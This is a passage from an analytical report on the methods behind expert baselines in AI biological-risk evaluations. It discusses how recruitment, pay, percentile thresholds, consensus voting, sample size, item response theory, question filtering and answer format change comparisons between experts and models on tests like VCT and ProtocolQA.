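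Each expert had up to five hours for a task and received $200 for finishing it, provided they had made a "reasonable effort". The three tasks, which all involved writing code, were designing DNA fragments, solving a problem about screening DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot.

Experts were not allowed to use AI. To enforce this, the researchers used a feature of Upwork, a freelancing website, that takes screenshots while people work. They also compared each submission by hand with AI-generated answers.

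Before scoring, the researchers corrected simple slips in the experts' code, such as wrong indentation, and excluded two incomplete submissions. Both decisions probably raised the expert scores a little. The experts spent 175 hours on the tasks in total, and their average scores were still low:

- 0.33 for designing DNA fragments (12 people)
- 0.22 for the screening problem (13 people)
- 0.20 for programming the robot (9 people)

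Every model outscored the median expert on every task, leaving aside the cases in which it refused to answer.

The 12 experts averaged 0.33 on the DNA fragments task, but most of them scored well above or well below that. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.71, ahead of only 58% of the experts, so five of them must have scored at least 0.71. For the overall average to be 0.33, the other seven can have averaged no more than about 0.07. The median expert was in this lower group, so a model could beat the median with a low score.

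Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in motivation, biological skill and coding ability explain the wide variation. Some experts made mistakes in biological reasoning, and others wrote code that did not do what they intended. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary for general readers, adds that the models outperformed the experts most consistently in coding.

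This makes the result harder to apply to a real attacker. Liu and colleagues point out that an expert would normally do the first two tasks with dedicated software or by hand, without writing a program. If a biologist fails only because of the code, the score is weak evidence of whether an attacker could get the same help from that biologist. The robot task is different because writing the program is the job itself. Liu and colleagues recommend that future studies let experts use the tools and methods they use at work.

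### How recruitment choices move the expert score

A lower expert score makes the same model look more dangerous, and a higher one makes it look safer. The table gives the likely direction of each effect, but few studies have measured the size of these effects.

| Choice | Effect on the expert score | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any advanced degree in the broad field | Lowers it | More dangerous |
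| Match questions to each expert's sub-field | Raises it | Less dangerous |
| Recruit everyone through one laboratory or network | Could do either | Depends on the network |
| Pay a flat fee | Probably lowers it | More dangerous |
| Pay a bonus for correct answers | Raises it | Less dangerous |
| Set a short time limit | Lowers it | More dangerous |
| Pay experts to prepare, or give feedback between tasks | Raises it | Less dangerous |
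| Require unfamiliar tools | Lowers it | More dangerous |
| Fail to notice secret use of AI | Usually raises it | Less dangerous |
| Exclude unfinished answers | Usually raises it | Less dangerous |

Recruiting through one network is convenient, but the people it reaches tend to resemble each other. Twelve virologists from one laboratory share methods and gaps in their knowledge, so their scores may agree closely but be a poor guide to how virologists elsewhere would score. Their scores could be too high if the laboratory is unusually good, or too low if it works on viruses the test doesn't cover. Gupta and colleagues recruited experts and less trained participants through much the same channels, including professors, university mailing lists and social media. These channels would reach a wider range of people than one laboratory, but they could still miss industry scientists and anyone whose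 work is secret.

Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. The flat ABC-Bench fee works out at $40 an hour for someone who used all five hours and $100 an hour for someone who finished in two. A flat fee attracts people who are free to take short jobs and gives them some reason to stop early. The incentive to stop early may have had only a modest effect here, because the experts reported using most of their time. SecureBio nevertheless acknowledges that the conditions of a motivated human actor are hard to reproduce. McCaslin and colleagues suggest financial rewards for high scores as one way to encourage experts to do their best, and warn that a poorly motivated group can lead evaluators to overstate a model's risk.

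Time limits vary widely between studies. The VCT experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Cai and colleagues allowed one hour for planning, four for generating designs and two for choosing among them. A virologist with a failed experiment might think about it for days and discuss it with colleagues, which the VCT rules did not allow. The published expert score therefore probably understates what an attacker would gain by recruiting that virologist. Half an hour is more realistic for an attacker who can only ask a stranger a question.

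Some evaluators give experts time to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, recruited 24 people with directly related research experience. It paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. During this time, they had only a summary of the problem they would later face. This preparation should help experts whose knowledge is slightly out of date or who come from a neighbouring speciality.

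To account for missing background, *SciPredict* had both experts and models answer the questions twice, first unaided and then after reading background material chosen for each task. Comparing the two rounds shows whether experts lacked a particular fact or could not have used it even if they had known it. The same method would suit WMDP, where a low expert score could have either cause.

Liu and colleagues think their experts would also have done better if they had seen their results on early tasks before starting later ones. Some might then have spent less time reading about the biology and more time checking their answers. A real project would provide this feedback, since a failed attempt shows that something is wrong.

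If experts secretly use AI, their average score moves towards the model's. Suppose ten experts would average 30% on a test without help, and a model scores 60%. If two of the experts copy the model's answers, the group's average rises to 36% and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, which would make the model look less dangerous.

None of the usual checks catches all AI use. Screenshots can miss a second device, and comparing submissions with AI answers can catch copying but not someone who asked a model to explain a concept. Cai and colleagues had participants install browser extensions that block AI-written search results and logged activity on the computers they provided, but made screen recording optional. Supervising experts in person would be more reliable but would limit recruitment to people who live nearby or can travel.

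### Whether baselines understate the best specialists

xAI has an interest in its warning that baselines probably understate "high-context experts", since this makes Grok 4.1's large leads on WMDP biology and VCT look less alarming. The company did not treat the warning as a reason to do nothing, however, and responded to the results by adding filters for restricted biological and chemical knowledge.

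The warning is plausible because short time limits, flat fees and unfamiliar tools all tend to lower expert scores, and a broad test covers areas that most specialists do not work in. It applies even to VCT, which compares scores within sub-areas, because the test's writers drew on problems from their own laboratories. Someone who had spent a month fixing one of those problems would probably recognise the answer at once, but another virologist in the same sub-area may never have met it.

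A baseline that uses the ideal person for every question represents a team that almost no attacker could assemble. An attacker is more likely to know an ordinary graduate than one of the few people in the world who have solved a given problem. If a model gives better advice than that graduate, it gives the attacker something new, even if a leading specialist would do better. A model can also be moderately good in many fields at once, whereas an attacker relying on specialists would need one for each.

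The argument for using ordinary experts is weaker when the attacker already has a specialist, such as a trained scientist leading the plot. That person needs little help in their own field, so a model that beats ordinary experts there may add nothing. The model could still help with work outside that field, where the specialist is at best an ordinary expert and often a novice.

Which experts to use therefore depends on the claim. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot replace an expert for an untrained attacker should compare it with ordinary PhD biologists, because a model that falls short of the world's best specialists could still give dangerous help. A developer who wants to show that a model surpasses specialists should compare it with specialists working in their own area, with enough time and their usual tools. If a developer can afford only one group, ordinary experts are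 the more cautious choice. A baseline that is too low may lead to unnecessary safeguards, but one that is too high could lead the developer to release a dangerous open-weight model that it cannot take back.

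## Averages, top scorers and consensus answers as the expert score

After a group of experts takes a test, the evaluator must reduce their scores to one number to compare with the model's. The 36 virologists who took VCT averaged 22.1%, which matches xAI's baseline of 22%. OpenAI draws a baseline of 31% from the same 36 people because it compares its models with a strong expert instead of an average one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI help scored 27.7% on VCT questions, which is above xAI's baseline but below OpenAI's.

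### The baselines OpenAI uses

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers four tests that help the company decide whether a model has reached the "High" level in biology. Each has an "indicative threshold" taken from expert scores. For three of them, the threshold is the 80th percentile, the score that about a fifth of the experts exceeded. The fourth uses a consensus baseline, the score obtained by answering each question as most experts did.

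| Test | Experts | Statistic | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 36 | 80th percentile (estimated) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 19 | 80th percentile | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not stated | Consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 80th percentile | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

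The tacit knowledge test has 60 unpublished four-option questions, which OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They cover things people usually learn by doing the work or by knowing others in the field.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test similar knowledge in written answers. PhD scientists wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. They then wrote three questions for each procedure. In each question, they introduced a mistake, described the failed result and asked what went wrong. According to Wallace and colleagues, the scientists submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52. Twelve other PhD scientists answered one question on each procedure, so the human baseline covers 52 of the test's 156 questions.

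Wallace and colleagues also used a set of long-form questions about biological threats, with an "approximate" expert baseline of 20%. They do not say how many experts it came from or how they calculated it, so readers cannot work out a margin of error and can use the baseline only for rough comparisons. A model that scored 60% would probably be ahead of the experts, but one that scored 25% might not be.

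OpenAI had dropped the long-form test from its set by September 2026 but still used the other four baselines. It is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because models now do so well on them that their scores may no longer show differences between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the same thresholds but describes a virology test of 350 questions, compared with 322 in the September card. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from the end of October, still includes ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and the virology questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has its own section on tests for the High level. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that card, that scores on those tests fell slightly.

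SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but compared it with the median expert. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an expert baseline of 21.6% for VCT and a model score of about 61%. The model outscores the experts whether the baseline is 22% or 31%. The choice of baseline still matters for ProtocolQA, and for any weaker model that scores between those two figures.

### How far a strong expert is above the average

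The distance between the average and the 80th percentile depends on how much the experts differ. Suppose their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two-thirds of them score within 15 points of the average. The 80th percentile of a normal distribution lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, and

0.84 × 15 ≈ 12.6 points.

With that spread, a threshold of 54% on ProtocolQA would imply an average expert score of about 41.4%, the same as Astra's score. Astra would then be level with the average PhD scientist, and the description of it in OpenAI's card as well below the threshold would still be correct.

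The standard deviation of 15 points is an assumption, but it appears fairly close to the spread of VCT scores. OpenAI reports that the 78th percentile on VCT was 30.8%, which it rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th percentile. The 30.8% score is 8.7 points above the average. In a normal distribution, the 78th percentile is 0.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation would be about 11 points.

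Expert scores do not always cluster around the average. On the DNA fragments task in ABC-Bench, experts tended to do either well or very badly, and the median was low while the 80th percentile was high. A model that scored 0.5 would have beaten the expert baseline if it was set at the median, but not if it was set at the 80th percentile.

Evaluators can also compare a model with the top scorer. SecureBio did this for an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 52.0% on VCT, placing it in the "100th percentile" because it outscored every expert who had taken the test. This comparison is easy to understand, but the top score tends to rise with the number of people tested. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of 12 experts would on average score about 24 points above the mean, and the best of 36 about 32 points above it. A developer could therefore make it easier for a model to beat every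 expert by recruiting fewer of them. The 80th percentile does not rise systematically with group size, although a small group gives a poor estimate of it.

### When the experts vote

A consensus baseline usually exceeds the average expert's score because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Take a question with two options and five experts, each of whom has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

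10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68%.

Voting raises the score by 8 points even though no expert knows more than before. The gain is larger with four options, as in OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, because people who are wrong may split their votes among three wrong answers. If they split evenly and a coin toss settles ties, the same five experts would score about 81% together. OpenAI's consensus baseline of 80% could therefore come from experts who individually scored around 60%, or from experts who scored 75% and made many of the same mistakes. The published figure fits both cases, so it does not show how much a single expert knows.

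Experts who trained in the same way do not answer independently, because they read the same textbooks, learned techniques from the same few laboratories and may have picked up the same mistaken rule of thumb. Suppose that each of five experts has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions but only a 30% chance on the other half, where the standard teaching is misleading. Their average score is 60%. On two-option questions, the majority would be right on 99% of the first half and 16% of the second, or about 58% overall, which is slightly worse than a single expert.

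Language models are an extreme case of the same problem. Wallace and colleagues had a model answer each multiple-choice question several times and took its most common answer, but this did not improve its score on the tacit knowledge test. One model's answers all come from the same training, so they probably share many of the same errors. A developer that compares one model with a panel of experts is comparing one source of advice with several, and cannot correct for this by running the model again.

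Refusals further complicate OpenAI's comparison. Astra's 63.3% on the tacit knowledge test equals 38 correct answers out of 60. Counting refusals as correct raises this to 54, so the model refused 16 questions. It would have needed to answer 10 of those correctly to match the experts' 48. It was right on 86% of the 44 questions it did answer, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the refused questions right, but nobody knows whether those questions were harder.

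### Few experts and few questions

The 12 scientists who took TroubleshootingBench are a sample of all the biologists who might have taken it, and another 12 would have had a different average. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average (the typical size of this sampling error) is

15 ÷ √12 ≈ 4.3 points.

A 95% confidence interval for a group this small extends 2.2 standard errors either way, or about ±9.5 points. If the experts averaged 40% and a model scored 45%, the interval would run from 30.5% to 49.5%, so the model's 5-point lead would not show that it beats such experts in general. Shrinking the interval to ±5 points would take about 37 experts, close to the number who took VCT.

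The 80th percentile is less certain than the average because it depends mostly on a few people. In a group of 12, it falls close to the third-highest scorer. For TroubleshootingBench, a standard approximation gives a margin of about ±12 points, though it is rough for so small a group. OpenAI's threshold of 36.4% could reasonably have been anywhere from about 24% to 48%. Astra's 48.4% is at the top of that range, and its score is clearly above the range only when refusals count as correct, which raises it to 63.5%.

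The 52 questions are also a sample, and they may happen to cover procedures that the model handles unusually well. Testing more experts would not remove the error that comes from having few questions. Giving people and models the same questions helps, since a hard set lowers both groups' scores, but the set could still favour one group by chance.

A hypothetical calculation shows which shortage matters more. Suppose that a model's lead over the average expert varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 50 points. This is realistic when every answer is simply right or wrong. With 52 questions, the margin of error from the questions alone is about ±14 points. The two sources of error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

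| Experts | Questions | Error from experts | Error from questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 52 | ±9.5 | ±14 | ±17 |
| 120 | 52 | ±2.7 | ±14 | ±14 |
| 12 | 156 | ±9.5 | ±8 | ±12 |

Having the same 12 people answer all 156 questions would improve the comparison more than recruiting another 108 people. The gain would be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because each procedure has three questions and someone who knows the procedure is likely to do well on all three.

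Published margins often leave out both kinds of error. SecureBio reports the 52.0% score on VCT with a margin of ±0.3 points. With 322 questions, the choice of questions alone would give a 95% margin of about ±5.5 points, so the ±0.3 must describe how much the score varies when the model retakes the test. That margin is useful for comparing two models on the same test, but it gives almost no indication of whether either would beat virologists on a new set of questions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the uncertainty in a model's score and how many times they ran the test, and expert scores should be reported the same way.

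### One adviser, the best adviser or a team

If an attacker knows only one biologist, and didn't choose that person for skill, they can expect roughly average help. The average expert score is therefore the right comparison for a claim that a model could replace such an adviser. The median is better when a few experts score far above or below the rest.

An attacker who can choose among several experts should do better. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three randomly chosen experts scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 12.7 points when the standard deviation is 15. That is almost exactly the 80th percentile, OpenAI's usual threshold, which therefore corresponds to an attacker who can consult three PhD scientists and pick the best. This is generous to the attacker, since a novice would struggle to tell which of the three was best. The top scorer out of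 36 is a suitable baseline only for claims about the limits of human expertise.

A consensus baseline treats experts as a team that votes on each answer without discussing it. Real teams discuss a problem and often defer to the member who has seen it before. If five experts each independently solved 30% of the questions on an open-ended test, three or more of them would solve a given question only 16% of the time, but at least one would solve it 83% of the time. A team that could recognise the right answer would therefore score far higher than its vote. To measure what a team can do, an evaluator would have to let its members take the test together.

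### How demanding the threshold should be

The main argument for a high threshold is that scores on desk-based tests can exaggerate practical ability, so narrowly beating the average expert is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A high percentile also makes some allowance for experts who were tired, poorly paid or working outside their speciality, since they mostly rank in the lower part of the group. False alarms are harmful because the safeguards they trigger block some legitimate researchers. And if every new model crosses the threshold, it no longer helps identify which models need the most attention.

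However, the High level concerns novices, who could gain a lot from advice no better than an average expert's. A model could score 5 points above the average expert on all four of OpenAI's tests and still miss every threshold. A reader who saw only the thresholds would then conclude that experts were ahead.

OpenAI does not treat its thresholds as strict rules. It classed Astra as High when three of the four scores were above the thresholds, and called the decision precautionary. It had been even more cautious with ChatGPT agent, a 2025 system that could carry out tasks online. OpenAI treated that system as High while saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. For three newer tests at the Critical level, OpenAI set provisional thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, without using expert test scores. Surveyed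 experts can say directly where they think danger begins, which no percentile can show, but their answers are opinions and 14 people is again a small group.

A demanding threshold is harder to defend when it is the only trigger for action. A developer could use two thresholds. If a model reached the expert average, the developer would run a trial with novices, and if it reached the 80th percentile, the developer would add safeguards without waiting for the trial. Astra missed the ProtocolQA threshold by 9 to 13 points, but under this approach it would have gone on to a trial if the average expert scored near the 41% estimated above.

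## How question difficulty and answer format change the comparison

The same model can score near expert level on one test and near novice level on another that is harder or uses a different answer format.

### One model on an easy test and a hard one

Educational testers use item response theory to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

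P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance approaches 100% on much easier questions and 0% on much harder ones.

Suppose a novice has an ability of −1, a model 0 and an expert 1, so the model is halfway between them. The table shows their expected scores on three hypothetical tests. The last column gives the model's share of the novice-to-expert gap, which is its lead over the novice divided by the expert's lead over the novice.

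| Test | Novice | Model | Expert | Model's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*b* = −2) | 73% | 88% | 95% | 68% |
| Medium (*b* = 0) | 27% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Hard (*b* = 2) | 5% | 12% | 27% | 32% |

On the easy test, the model scores 7 points below the expert and looks nearly expert. On the hard test, it scores 7 points above the novice and less than half as high as the expert. Scores bunch together near 0% and 100%, so an easy test understates the model's difference from the expert, and a hard test understates its difference from the novice.

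VCT is so hard that virologists averaged only 22%. A model somewhat weaker than a virologist would score about the same as a novice, and a developer could easily mistake that low score for a lack of useful knowledge.

Comparing odds instead of percentages avoids this problem if the Rasch model holds. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, shows that dividing one test-taker's odds by another's cancels out the question's difficulty. In the example, the model's odds of a correct answer are about 2.7 times the novice's on all three tests. The odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues reported for novices with AI would correspond to a gain in ability of about 1.4, somewhat more than the gap between the novice and the model in the example.

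### Guessing and blunt questions

The formula lets the chance of success fall to zero, but a person who knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. A guessing term *c* corrects for this:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

With *c* at 25%, the novice, model and expert score 80%, 91% and 96% on the easy test and 29%, 34% and 45% on the hard one. The expert's lead over the novice on the hard test shrinks from 22 points to 17. The model leads the novice on that test by only 5 points, which a 50-question test can't reliably detect.

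The model's share of the gap stays the same, because guessing shrinks every gap by a quarter. But the odds ratio between the model and the novice changes, to about 2.6 on the easy test and 1.3 on the hard one. Odds ratios are therefore safer on multiple-response tests, where guessing adds very little to scores, than on single-choice tests like WMDP.

Questions also differ in how well they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied the answers of up to 192 AI models on eight tests of refusal and truthfulness. They rejected the Rasch model on all eight because it assumes every question separates test-takers equally well. The statistical model they preferred multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty (θ − *b*) by each question's discrimination, *a*, which varied roughly tenfold within each test.

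On a question with a difficulty of zero and a discrimination of 0.3, the novice in the example would have a 43% chance of answering correctly and the expert 57%. If the discrimination were ten times higher, at 3, their chances would be 5% and 95%. Two tests of the same average difficulty can therefore show very different gaps between experts and novices if one has more badly worded or ambiguous questions.

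Adding a guessing term improved the fit on only one of the eight tests. This is unsurprising because the models had no short list of answers to guess from. The term would probably help more on WMDP, which is multiple-choice.

### Whether people and models share a scale

The worked example assumes that questions are equally hard for people and models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of assumption in *Position*. They argue that researchers must establish measurement invariance before comparing people's and models' scores as measures of the same trait. Measurement invariance means that a person and a model with the same level of the trait would have the same chance of giving any particular answer. Without it, they say, a test can give a model a score that doesn't measure the trait.

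The objection is aimed mainly at claims that models have human-like intelligence or personality, but it also applies to tests of hazardous knowledge. Grok 4.1 scored 39 points above experts on VCT and 43 points below experts on reading scientific figures. If both tests measured ability on a single scale, whoever was ahead on one should be ahead on the other. Different experts took the two tests, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps in opposite directions.

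Studies of individual questions have produced mixed results. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of models to estimate the difficulty of questions in six general tests. These estimates mostly had little or no correlation with the measures of difficulty that people use, such as school grade, expert ratings and answer length. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a mathematics test. On several other tests, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for the models. However, these measures only predict what people will find hard, and experts can be wrong about that.

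*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, used people's actual answers to group the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 18% of the puzzles on which all three judgments were wrong and 47% of those on which all three were right. The pattern was less clear for smaller models such as Mistral 7B, which solved no more than about 8% of any group. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three judgments were wrong.

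Word puzzles that people find hard tend to be harder for models too, but a strong model can still solve most of the ones that people cannot. Virology is very different from word puzzles, so the link may be stronger or weaker there. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models standing in for human test-takers can preserve much of the human ordering of questions by difficulty, but how much they preserve varies widely between subjects and tests.

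Scores can still be compared despite this objection, because an attacker who needs the answer to a particular question benefits from a correct one however the model arrived at it. The assumption of a shared scale matters when a developer generalises from the test to everything else an attacker might need. A virologist who scores 22% on VCT can also handle equipment, recognise odd results and do much else that the test leaves out. A model with the same score may lack those abilities, or have others that a virologist lacks.

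Directly checking for a shared scale would take far more people than most baselines include. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that human testing data often come from thousands of test-takers, whereas expert baselines on hazardous-knowledge tests come from a few dozen people at most. Using more models does not fully solve the problem. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that estimation methods able to handle large tests could give unreliable rankings and question difficulties when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unusually distributed. With so few experts, it is safer to report human and model scores separately for easy, medium and hard questions than to estimate a single ability for each group.

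### How writers choose the questions

Test writers usually try out their questions and discard some of them. The rule they use affects the gap between experts and everyone else.

Suppose that 40% of the questions in a hypothetical pool need only general science and the other 60% need specialist training.

| Group | General questions | Specialist questions | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 80% | 30% | 50% |
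| Model | 90% | 50% | 66% |
| Experts | 80% | 70% | 74% |

If the test writers keep only the questions that non-experts tend to fail, the remaining questions will be mostly specialist ones. The experts' lead over non-experts then grows from 24 points to 40, and their lead over the model from 8 points to 20. This is a sensible way to build a test of specialist knowledge, and SecureBio and GPQA both tried out questions on non-experts. But the resulting expert lead applies only to the kind of question that was kept. An attacker's project would also involve many general questions, on which the model in this example beats the experts.

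Selecting questions that non-experts got wrong also selects for their bad luck. Suppose three non-experts guess blindly at four-option questions, and the question writers keep only those that all three got wrong. About 42% of the questions remain (0.75³), and the three score zero on them by construction. Three new people who knew just as little would score 25% on average. If the writers published the first group's score as the novice baseline, a model that guessed at random would appear 25 percentage points better than a novice.

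Question selection also affects expert scores. The GPQA Diamond questions were chosen partly because expert checkers had got them right, so those checkers' score on the subset is probably higher than new experts would achieve. Selection can also push expert scores down to zero. According to Vals AI, up to five domain experts attempted each problem in BioMysteryBench, a biology test from Anthropic, and the problems that none of them solved were labelled "human-difficult". A model that solves one of these has beaten those experts, but another expert might have solved it too.

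A human baseline should come from people who took no part in writing or selecting the questions. Writers know the answers, and choosing questions based on how people did in a trial affects those people's scores. The virologists who provided the VCT baseline had not seen the questions before, and OpenAI had a separate group of scientists answer TroubleshootingBench.

Some test writers use models to filter the questions, which lowers model scores. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes how the researchers behind MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, ran eight models on an earlier test and removed the 5,886 questions that most of the models answered correctly. Removing these questions leaves more room to measure later progress, but it can distort comparisons between models and people.

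In an extreme case, a model and a group of experts each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, with no connection between the questions they get right. If the test's writers remove the 600 questions the model answered correctly, it scores zero on the remaining 400, while the experts still score 60%. A new model trained on similar data would probably share many of the old one's mistakes and also score low. Its low score would be poor evidence that it was safe, because the test would contain few of the questions it could answer. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also scoring people and models on a random sample of the original pool.

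### Questions that no longer separate models

A question that every model answers correctly cannot show which model is better. In item response theory, a question's informativeness is *P*(1 − *P*) multiplied by the square of its discrimination, where *P* is the test-taker's chance of success. A question with a 50% chance of success is about 25 times as informative as one with a 99% chance and the same discrimination. This is why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could closely estimate a model's score on several whole tests from roughly ten questions chosen to suit its ability.

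Tests saturate, or lose their usefulness, as models improve and more questions become easy for every model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used tests of language models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that all the publicly described biological-risk tests it examined had saturated rapidly, including some designed to measure practical laboratory skills.

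In RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied item response theory, along with a taxonomy for interpreting the results, to tests of biology that could be used for good or harm. They asked what the results can reveal about new AI capabilities. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but a set of harder tasks still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

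Overall scores may understate recent progress on the hardest questions, where it may matter most. In a hypothetical test, an older and a newer model both answer 98% of the easiest four-fifths of the questions correctly. On the hardest fifth, the older model scores 20% and the newer one 60%. Experts score 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the hardest.

| Questions | Older model | Newer model | Experts |
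|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest four-fifths | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| Hardest fifth | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Whole test | 82% | 90% | 70% |

Both models beat the experts on the whole test, and the newer model scored only slightly higher than the older one. On the hardest questions, the older model scored below the experts and the newer one scored twice as high as they did. A developer who tracked only the total score would have concluded too early that the models had overtaken the experts, and then missed the change that mattered, which was the newer model overtaking them on the hardest questions. To see that change, the developer would need the experts' answers to each question, because their average score on the whole test is the wrong baseline for its hardest part.

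The link between RAND's finding and real-world risk is theoretical. A model that has learned to answer the hardest written questions may have removed an obstacle for an attacker, or it may have gained a skill that matters only on tests. A study of people using the model would be better evidence of which is true.

Whether a question is informative also depends on who is taking the test. A small model may have a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that every leading model gets right, so the question can still help compare small models with each other or with people. Developers of small open-weight models should therefore be cautious about using a list of informative questions chosen for the strongest systems.

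### Single-choice and multiple-response scores on VCT

OpenAI's report on o3, a model released in April 2025, gives scores on a single-choice version of VCT. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. When SecureBio later gave both models the multiple-response version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been unable to measure further improvement.

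The report on o3 used an early version of VCT with slightly different questions, so some of the change in scores could have come from the questions rather than the format. But both models answered the same questions within each version, so the single-choice test missed a difference between them that the later test detected.

Part of the explanation may be that multiple-response marking magnifies small differences in knowledge. If each question has four statements and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently, the chance of getting the whole question right is *p*⁴. Under this assumption, o1's score of 35% means judging about 77% of the statements correctly, and o3's 44% means about 81%. Partial knowledge is more often enough on a single-choice question, because a test-taker can rule out the wrong options or notice that one looks most plausible.

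The same calculation puts the virologists, who scored 22%, at about 69% of statements judged correctly. So o3 scored twice as high as the experts, but its share of correctly judged statements was only about 12 percentage points higher. These figures are rough because real statements are not independent and many questions have more than four of them. Still, they suggest that "twice the expert score" exaggerates how much more the model knew.

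The virologists scored 22% on the multiple-response version, so their score is a fair baseline only for models that answered the same version. On that version, o1 scored 13 points higher than they did. Comparing its single-choice score of 59% with their 22% would overstate its lead as 37 points.

Because of this mismatch, even a small model that knew no virology could appear to outperform working virologists. Random guessing on four-option questions is expected to score 25%, which is higher than the virologists' 22%.

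Grok 4.1's score of 61% may have the same problem. xAI describes VCT only as a "multiple-choice benchmark", which could mean either format, and sets the model's score beside the expert score of 22%. A year later, SecureBio also measured the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61%, and SecureBio's tests use either multiple-response or open-ended questions. It would be surprising if Grok 4.1 had already reached that level under the same conditions. An easier format or xAI's use of only text questions could explain Grok 4.1's score.

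No fixed formula converts a score from one format to the other. For example, o1 and o3 had the same single-choice score but different multiple-response scores. To get an expert baseline for single-choice VCT, an evaluator would therefore need to give that version to a new group of virologists.

### Two human scores for ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA, the set of questions about failed laboratory procedures, has two published human scores, 79% in xAI's card and 54% in OpenAI's. The 79% comes from the original multiple-choice version. OpenAI removed the answer choices and had experts write their own answers.

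OpenAI's figure is also an 80th percentile, so the average expert scored lower than that. The drop from the first group's score to the second group's average must therefore be more than 25 points. Some of the drop could be because different people took the test, but the format is probably the main cause, because it is much easier to recognise a plausible explanation for a failed experiment than to think of one.

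Mixing up the two versions can make the same model look much better or worse:

- Grok 4.1 scored 79% on the version with options, level with people. Set beside OpenAI's 54%, it would seem to be 25 points ahead of a strong expert.
- GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on the open-ended version, 13 points below OpenAI's threshold. Set beside the 79%, it would seem to be 38 points behind the experts.

Comparing the two models' scores directly would make the newer one look only about half as good at fixing experiments. Reed and colleagues credit OpenAI with clearly stating in its o3 report that it had changed the format, which is enough for a careful reader to avoid this mistake.

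The open-ended version has remained difficult even for models with extra training. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's models trailed experts most at fixing protocols. They had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, to find the errors, but it still fell short of the expert baseline. They might have missed this weakness if they had used only the multiple-choice version.

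Open-ended questions are usually more realistic for judging misuse, because someone whose experiment has failed has no list of possible explanations that includes the right one. But a person or another model has to mark the answers, and a generous marker can raise a score as easily as a list of options can. The same marker should grade people and models by the same rubric, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each answer.

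### Text-only models and questions with images

Experts averaged 22.1% across all 322 VCT questions. A text-only model can attempt only 101 of them, so that average may not be the right baseline for it. xAI used this baseline for Grok 4.1, and developers of small text-only models will be tempted to do the same.

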